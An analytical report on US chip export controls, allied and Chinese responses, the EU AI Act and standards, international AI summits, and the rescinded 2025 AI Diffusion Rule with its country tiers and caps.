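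BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned factories, but reviewed applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from trusted countries. Soon afterwards, it gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their Chinese plants.

The chip restriction initially applied only to chips that both reached a performance score of 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore slowed the data links on its best chips and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

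The density limit stops a chipmaker from avoiding the controls by splitting a large chip into several small ones. An H100 scores about 16,000 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a density of about 20. Split into four, it would give chips that each score about 4,000, below the 4,800 threshold, but each would have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be about 20. The strictest control also covers any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would cover all four.

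### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The October 2022 controls on chipmaking machines would have failed if other countries had kept selling such machines to China. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains why. The United States had restricted 11 kinds of machine for which no foreign substitute existed. China would probably have needed decades to replace them on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of these markets because American firms dominated them. Once American firms were barred from selling to China, these companies might have found it worth developing rival machines, which they could later have sold everywhere. The United States would then have lost revenue and gained new competitors while hardly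 slowing China down.

Washington also wanted to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines that came almost entirely from Dutch and Japanese companies. In 2019 these companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing exports to China of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, that year. It still allowed sales of the next most advanced kind, immersion machines, which shine ultraviolet light through a layer of water.

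The American government had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan since well before October 2022. It could have tried to impose its terms through the foreign direct product rule, since the chipmaking machines rely on American technology. According to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, it applied the rule to chips but not to the machines that make them, and kept asking the allies to act. Exempting the machines was both a concession and a threat, because the government could still apply the rule to them later.

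CSIS gives two reasons why the United States acted alone. Chinese factories were buying machines as fast as they could because they expected controls, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. In December 2022 the United States also put China's leading lithography company, SMEE, on the Entity List, which made it harder for SMEE to build replacements for Dutch and Japanese machines.

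The three governments reached an agreement in Washington in late January 2023. The Japan Times (2023) reported that they planned no public announcement and that some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". The allies wanted secrecy because China had used trade to punish countries before. CSIS credits the deal partly to the administration's willingness to respect that wish.

The Netherlands also had a legal problem. Its export controls normally follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a list of sensitive goods that 42 countries agree on by consensus. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the list does not cover them. Russia is a member and would have vetoed any change. European Union controls require the consent of every member state, but EU law lets a single government restrict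 goods if they might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or for reasons of public security. In CSIS's judgement, the long American passages on nuclear weapons modelling were accurate, and they also reminded the Dutch of this power.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced export controls on immersion lithography machines to parliament on 8 March 2023. Later that month Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, to take effect in July. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that both governments were careful not to take sides in public. Neither named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States. Japan applied its controls to every destination, and its trade minister denied having any one country in mind. The Dutch gave their own reasons, including avoiding unwanted strategic dependence and keeping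 their technological lead.

Both governments also kept control over decisions about their own companies. In 2024 Washington wanted them to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China, but neither imposed a general ban. In October 2023 BIS had claimed authority over sales of some older ASML immersion machines to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those machines under its own licensing, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch accepted a restriction to regain control over it.

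In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes two new versions of the rule, along with controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. One version covers chipmaking equipment bound for China. The other covers goods for companies with a new "footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. A country could therefore avoid American jurisdiction by adopting much of American policy. The Atlantic Council regards the January 2025 plan to sort countries into tiers for chip access as the culmination of these controls.

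### China's replies

China at first responded in ways that did little harm to itself. It held up mergers of American chip companies on antitrust grounds, opened a cybersecurity review of the US memory maker Micron, and challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization. Its ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, warned that the Dutch decision would "not be without consequences".

China responded with export controls of its own in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its detailed rules. Its commerce ministry announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from 1 August. Manufacturers use the two metals in radar, fast electronics, fibre-optic cable and infrared equipment, and China produced nearly all of the world's primary gallium. Like the Japanese rules, the Chinese ones named no target country. Chinese customs recorded no exports of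 either metal in August, but shipments resumed within months as the ministry granted licences. Licensing let Beijing show that it could cut off supply without committing itself to doing so.

On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its new controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also forbade people in other countries to pass on Chinese supplies to American buyers, claiming authority over foreigners who traded in its goods, as Washington had done with Huawei's suppliers. China added restrictions on rare earths in 2025. Each step made joining American controls more costly for the allies, who also needed Chinese materials.

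### What the controls did to firms

The most detailed evidence on American companies comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They took 732 Chinese organisations from three BIS lists and used supply chain records to find their American suppliers. For each supplier, they compared the three years before and after a customer's listing with the same years at similar-sized firms in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

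The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the law required. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed at least 60 percent fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would be listed next or would pass goods on to listed ones. Within three years, the suppliers had found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent, though their investment did not fall significantly. Banks also lent them less and charged them more for loans.

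On average, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent further than expected in the 20 days after a listing, or $857 million per company. Across the 156 suppliers in the sample, that comes to about $130 billion, the study's headline figure. This figure reflects investors' expectations of lost profits, not money already lost. It also excludes any benefit of the controls to American security, which the economists did not try to measure. They cite work by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, whose model suggests that broad restrictions on semiconductors could leave the United States better off overall.

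Listed Chinese companies adapted faster. They replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already sold to them saw their revenue rise, and the effect was stronger for companies in countries allied with the United States. The talks with the Netherlands and Japan were meant to solve this problem. Crosignani and colleagues' main example is ASML, which sold more to China for years before the Dutch government stepped in. The number of suppliers doesn't measure quality, however, and a new Chinese supplier may offer a much worse product. The economists also cite Han, Jiang and Mei, who found that American controls pushed Chinese firms to innovate in ways that rely less on American technology.

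Trade statistics give a different impression. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched the products under American export controls to detailed customs codes and compared how US exports to China and to other countries changed between 2017 and 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they had expected. Both studies could be right, because a ban on selling to some Chinese companies can badly hurt those companies' suppliers while total exports of the same products to China stay steady.

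These results cover an earlier period. The share price data end in 2022 and the supply chain records in 2023, and the listings that the New York Fed economists studied restricted particular companies, not China as a whole. The big US toolmakers continued to do well in China, partly because the controls still allowed many sales to factories making older kinds of chips. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia in China's AI chip market. The controls and China's response to them have given Chinese buyers a domestic alternative, but it cannot yet supply them on anything like Nvidia's scale.

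## The contest over AI rules and technical standards, 2021–2026

The European Union has more influence over what foreign companies can sell than over what they can buy, because few companies want to give up its market of 450 million people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The act binds the American and Chinese companies that build the leading models, but few other governments have adopted its strictest rules, and the EU has postponed a large part of it.

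### Which foreign developers the AI Act binds

The AI Act covers anyone who sells, imports or uses AI systems in the EU, wherever they are located, as Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* notes. It also covers a foreign company whose system produces results for use in the EU, such as an Indian contractor that scores job applicants for a German employer. A developer can still avoid the Act by staying out of Europe, so its reach is narrower than that of the American foreign direct product rule, which can cover a sale between two companies that never deal with the United States.

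Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan, under strict conditions. Most other uses face few rules or none.

Lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

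The Act presumes that a model belongs to this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. Running at their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 12 days, but chips rarely run that fast in practice.

A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, however little it sells in Europe. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7 percent, according to HWSW's Hungarian report *Élesedtek az AI Act szankciói*.

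The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

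### How a technical standard becomes a requirement

The EU AI Act often states a goal, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the method to technical standards. Several bodies write these standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies take part in its technical work. The main European bodies for AI standards are CEN and CENELEC.

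Suppose a company has its own procedure for testing whether a hiring system is biased. Its engineers join their national standards body and propose the procedure as a draft. Other national bodies amend it and vote, and ISO and IEC publish the result as a voluntary standard. CEN and CENELEC may then adopt it as a European standard, and the Commission may cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A competitor with a different method has to prove that its method meets them.

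World Trade Organization rules extend the reach of international standards by requiring governments to base technical regulations on them where relevant ones exist. A company whose proposal becomes the standard has little to change, while its competitors abroad have to adapt. This is one reason governments care who sits on the committees that write standards. In 2019, Chinese companies including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and governments in Africa and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy.

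The EU has tried to keep control of this process. Under a 2022 law, only the national standards bodies of European countries can make decisions on standards the Commission requests, so that foreign companies can't outvote them. For AI, the European committee wrote its own standard for quality management instead of relying on the international one, ISO/IEC 42001. The international standard helps an organisation manage its own risks and objectives, whereas the Act covers harm to other people.

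The European standards are late, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. Developers can rely instead on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code helps a company show that it complies, but does not give it the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

The code also shows companies influencing regulators. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities would trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do the same. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

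### Which governments copied the Act

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of national rules. It covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by its definition. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, setting and monitoring prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They accepted only original texts and recorded when a completed search found no rules. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

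One paper found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, so the subjects have spread widely, but only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding. More than half of those belong to the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, apply the EU's. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

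| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | A general AI law with duties for developers |
| Brazil | 18 | Rules for courts, elections and crime; a general bill is still in committee |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Two laws on online safety and crime, with no duties for model developers |
| South Korea | 8 | A general AI law with a higher threshold than the EU's |
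| Japan | 0 | Ministry guidance and government purchasing rules |
| Chile | 0 | A stalled bill |

South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's AI Act. It took effect in January 2026 and also uses training compute to identify the most capable models. But its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest rules for models but not Korea's. The penalties differ far more, with Korea's maximum fine set at 30 million won, about $20,000. The Korean government also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

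Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties and relies on guidance, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Companies must also pass the government's checks to sell it generative AI, whatever the guidance's formal status.

Chile's government modelled its bill closely on the AI Act, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted. Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted general laws with mandatory duties for developers, but neither has passed one. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI, which experts attribute to its reliance on the reach of the EU's law.

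These counts measure similarity, which does not prove copying. Governments also drew on the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023, which set out principles for developers of advanced AI. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, and this tilts the comparison towards the EU. But they left out rules that apply to AI in general, so they would miss a country that copied the Act's approach to high-risk uses. Vietnam, which is not in their sample, passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI by risk. The mapping is therefore good evidence that the EU's duties on model developers have not spread, but weaker evidence about whether the rest of the Act has.

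National AI strategies show a similar pattern. In *AI's shadow global governance*, published by Arab News, the political scientist J.P. Singh describes his team's statistical comparison of the topics in more than 70 countries' plans. EU members cluster around balancing competitiveness with ethical concerns, and Spain also belongs to a Latin American group. Neither the United States nor China clusters with any other country. Ideas evidently spread between countries that share languages and institutions, though a strategy commits a government to much less than a law does.

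Some lawyers think other democracies should not copy the Act at all. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that EU digital law uses the language of fundamental rights but mainly serves to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. If they are right, a country with a different history can reject the Act without neglecting its citizens' rights, which removes one of the main reasons for following Europe.

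### Whether companies follow European rules elsewhere

Even where no government copies the Act, Bradford's Brussels Effect can work through companies that find it impractical to keep a separate standard for Europe. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views of whether this holds for AI. Christoph (2026) argues that it mostly does not. Companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to comply with the EU's data protection law, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) disagrees, because the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

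Each view fits a different part of the law. Developers can easily keep documents for European customers in Europe, although anyone in the world can read a training summary published in Brussels. Safety training is hard to confine to one region. A developer can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. So far, the code mostly covers things that several leading developers had already promised to do, so its own effect is hard to isolate. The clearest test will come when the AI Office orders a change that a developer does not want to make.

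### The summits and global rules

Governments have discussed common rules at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and the EU all signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. By the Paris summit in February 2025, this agreement had broken down. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said America would not accept foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

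The United States, China and more than 80 other countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was voluntary, so signing it was compatible with that position. At the summit, President Macron of France defended Europe against the charge that it cared only about regulation.

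Chinese leaders have taken advantage of the American refusal by presenting China as the more cooperative power. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit in South Korea, which President Trump did not attend, President Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). In July 2026, Xi said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

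Trump and Xi met at the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen, on 19 November 2026. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI (Super Intelligence), his administration's name for all AI. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

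Trump objects to rules that other countries could help write and enforce against American companies. He had agreed with Xi in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Four days before his Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Xi's position appeals to governments with no frontier developers, and it requires little of China until states agree on a binding text. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the talks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

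### American pressure on EU digital law

The US government has also put direct pressure on the EU. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels objected to the draft code of practice. Its strongest threats, however, have concerned the Digital Markets Act rather than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and users.

On 21 July 2026, Reuters reported that 25 US lawmakers had asked Trump to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo (2026), *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Three days later, he announced one in response to an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act (Ingham (2026), *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). The investigation falls under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which lets the government impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices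 it judges unfair. But on 22 November, Politico reported that trade officials were still preparing investigations of EU, South Korean and Australian digital rules, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*.

In November 2025, after repeated American warnings of such an investigation, South Korea had already promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against US companies. The promise covered rules for online platforms and the fees telecoms operators might charge for traffic. Korea still brought its AI law into force two months later. Governments that depend on American trade may find it easier to keep an AI law with tiny fines than a platform law that threatens Google's profits.

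### Why the EU delayed its own law

The EU softened the AI Act. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after Trump's announcement. They postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys now start in August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to buy time.

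The July timing is a coincidence, since Parliament and the member states had approved the text in June. Outside pressure could still have shaped the proposal, which came nine months after Vance's speech and four months after a trade deal with Washington. But the demand for simpler rules in Europe predates Trump's re-election. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of EU digital law in September 2024. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that EU lawmakers hurried the delay through because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. Many governments had been slow to name their enforcement authorities, and the technical standards did not exist.

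The content of the amendments also suggests that they had domestic causes and were probably not a concession to Washington. The high-risk rules that the EU postponed fall heavily on European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the rules for general-purpose models, which it did not postpone, fall mostly on American developers. The EU also gave the AI Office sole authority over certain systems built on those models, and powers to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

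Domestic and American pressure overlap, because American companies also lobby in Brussels and the threat of tariffs helps Europeans who already want lighter rules. But the domestic reasons look sufficient to explain the delay, and no published evidence shows that the Commission agreed to it in exchange for lower tariffs. American pressure may have had more effect on how boldly the EU enforces its laws, which is harder to observe.

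By late November 2026, US threats seemed to be losing force. European leaders were considering an EU-wide digital tax on companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million, including Google, Meta and Amazon. The US State Department, Ireland and Malta opposed it, and any new EU tax needs the consent of every member state, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. But diplomats told Politico that many governments were less afraid of a clash after Trump's party lost the midterm elections. Much of what they had feared from Washington had already happened. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one diplomat said, according to Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*.

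## The US plan to rank countries for chip access, 2025

In January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before exporters had to start complying.

### Three groups of countries

Earlier US controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from China's armed forces, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would require exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips to any country. It would exempt, cap or refuse buyers according to where they were based, and commentators soon called the three groups tiers.

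Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it chose places whose governments guarded against diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions.

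Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. Nothing changed for them, and BIS would still presume denial of export license applications.

All other countries, about 150, fell into tier 2. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were also in tier 2, although all six belong to NATO. CSIS infers that Washington applied an unofficial second test, admitting to tier 1 only allies whose export enforcement closely matched its own.

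A company's treatment also depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a Singaporean company with a data centre in Germany would not get the German exemption.

### What the caps allowed

BIS gave each tier 2 country a cap of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027 together. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* puts the exact score of an Nvidia H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100, at 15,832. The cap therefore came to

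790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

CSIS estimates that this many H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. Once a country had used up its cap, BIS would refuse further applications.

Buyers could get more in several ways:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
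| Certified tier 2 company, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed only a notice to BIS and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap through an agreement that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these agreements as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with America's.

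The largest allowances went to certified data centres. A tier 2 company could apply for national certification, which involved a review by four US departments and questions about its business with the Chinese government and military. Each certified company had its own allowance in each country, separate from the country cap, and a country could host several certified companies. Three of them together could have installed about 960,000 H100s in one country by 2027, 19 times the basic cap, so the cap was much tighter for uncertified buyers than for countries as a whole. BIS set the allowances to keep each company about 12 months behind the computing clusters needed for the most advanced models.

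Companies from tier 1 could apply for a universal certification that let them build data centers almost anywhere outside tier 3. In return they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in tier 1 countries and no more than 7 percent in any single tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

CSIS points out that the cap of 790 million TPP would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,200 GB300s. The total compute is the same, since each newer chip is more powerful. But the leading developers' clusters were growing every year, so a fixed cap would have left tier 2 buyers further behind.

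### What the rule meant for Malaysia

According to CSIS, Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to the newest AI chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 50,000 chips in Malaysia's cap would have drawn about 70 megawatts, or some 4 percent of the capacity suited to AI. An agreement with Washington would have raised the share to 8 percent.

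Malaysian operators could have sought certification for the rest. But many had borrowed heavily and needed tenants quickly, so CSIS expected them to lease their buildings to American cloud companies that could get approval sooner. The 7 percent limit constrained those companies too. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have pushed it over the limit. A company with a million H100s worldwide could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while one with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. The limit therefore favoured the largest cloud companies. SemiAnalysis made this point in the subtitle of its *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

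Malaysia also illustrates Washington's worry about Chinese companies using advanced chips abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity there by 2027, about nine times what the chips allowed under the cap would have filled. US law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad but did not stop them from renting computing power from others.

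### Limits on model weights

The rule also required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties on models. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for tier 1 countries and denial for all others. Companies from tier 1 could still store such weights in tier 2 countries if they met security conditions. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips.

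BIS reasoned that anyone who stole a model's weights once could copy them without limit and more easily remove the safeguards. It therefore exempted open-weight models, whose weights were already available to anyone, and closed models less capable than the best open one, which there was little reason to steal. It did not restrict the use of models over the internet, so a Malaysian hospital could still have used the best American models that way, though a Malaysian company could not have kept a copy of one.

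### The bargain and its critics

BIS wanted the most capable models to be trained in places it trusted, and to use access to chips as a reward for better security elsewhere. Its officials accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. They offered more chips to governments and companies that adopted American safeguards, on terms that Washington wrote alone. BIS published caps for three years to give industry some certainty, but set none for later years. A government that rewrote its export controls to double its cap would have had no assurance about its cap in 2028.

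The ranking offended governments that considered themselves close allies. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel the slight "bitterly" because they had supported American security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine. Only four tier 2 countries had plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres, so Washington risked offending about 150 governments mainly to restrain a handful of markets.

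Chip and cloud companies also objected. Zipp (2025) reports in *The Final Countdown* that a major AI chip maker called the controls "misguided". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls in general would push China to develop its own chips and chipmaking tools. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, published three increasingly urgent blog posts. Both companies stood to lose sales, which gave them a reason to overstate the damage but doesn't make them wrong.

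Some analysts expected buyers to turn to China. The rule's defenders replied that Huawei had little to sell them, and CSIS agreed that this was true in the short term. It put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 for Nvidia's best chip, and expected China to keep most of its limited output at home. CSIS was more worried that Tier 2 countries might gradually pool their money to develop modest chips of their own and build on Chinese open-weight models, which the rule did not restrict.

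Defenders also noted that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in tier 1, so most countries would hardly notice the caps. CSIS replied that telling a country it is unlikely to lead is different from forbidding it to try. Some tier 2 countries would have gained, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia who had needed a licence for any advanced chip could have placed small orders without one.

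The best case for the rule depends on timing. CSIS concedes that Washington might accept other countries' resentment if it believed that the spread of AI was very dangerous and that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most tasks, was only two or three years away. In theory, imposing terms is worthwhile over such a short period. But this is a weak defence of the system, which was meant to secure American control of AI supply for decades.

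### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and held back innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, when it issued new controls.

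In its announcement, the administration did not dispute that chips were reaching China through other countries. The decision surprised CSIS, which had thought Trump more likely than not to keep and expand the rule because the caps gave him bargaining power. The administration may have concluded that it could bargain better without them. When caps are published, every buyer knows what to expect, and it is awkward to give one country a much better deal than its neighbour. The administration preferred to negotiate with individual governments, as it did with the Gulf states that same month.

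### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

On the day it dropped the caps, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is based on a provision that forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service a controlled item if they know that someone has broken US export law in connection with it.

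BIS reasoned that a Chinese company designing an advanced AI chip probably uses American design software, and that the factory making it probably uses tools derived from American technology. The foreign direct product rule would therefore cover the chip. The designer would have needed a US licence to send its design to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. They probably had neither, so making the chip probably broke US export rules, and anyone who uses it later, in any country, may be breaking US law too. BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and listed imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. It made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

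In its first announcement, the department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" might bring penalties. Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* that within days the department removed those words and said it was only alerting industry to the risks. The new wording softened the announcement more than the law, since the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and lists the same penalties.

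Beijing objected to both versions. China and the United States had just agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs sharply, and on 19 May China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining that agreement. The ministry argued that the revised notice still discriminated against Chinese products and distorted the market, according to *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance* (Li, 2025). Two days later, it warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. A foreign company with business in both countries could now face American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them on American instructions. The ministry also appealed to other governments, arguing that the guidance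 took away their right to develop advanced chips, China Daily (2025) reported.

Few companies outside China had to make that choice, because Huawei had hardly any chips to export. Buyers in China that the US government had already cut off had little more to lose.

### Learning from a rule that was never enforced

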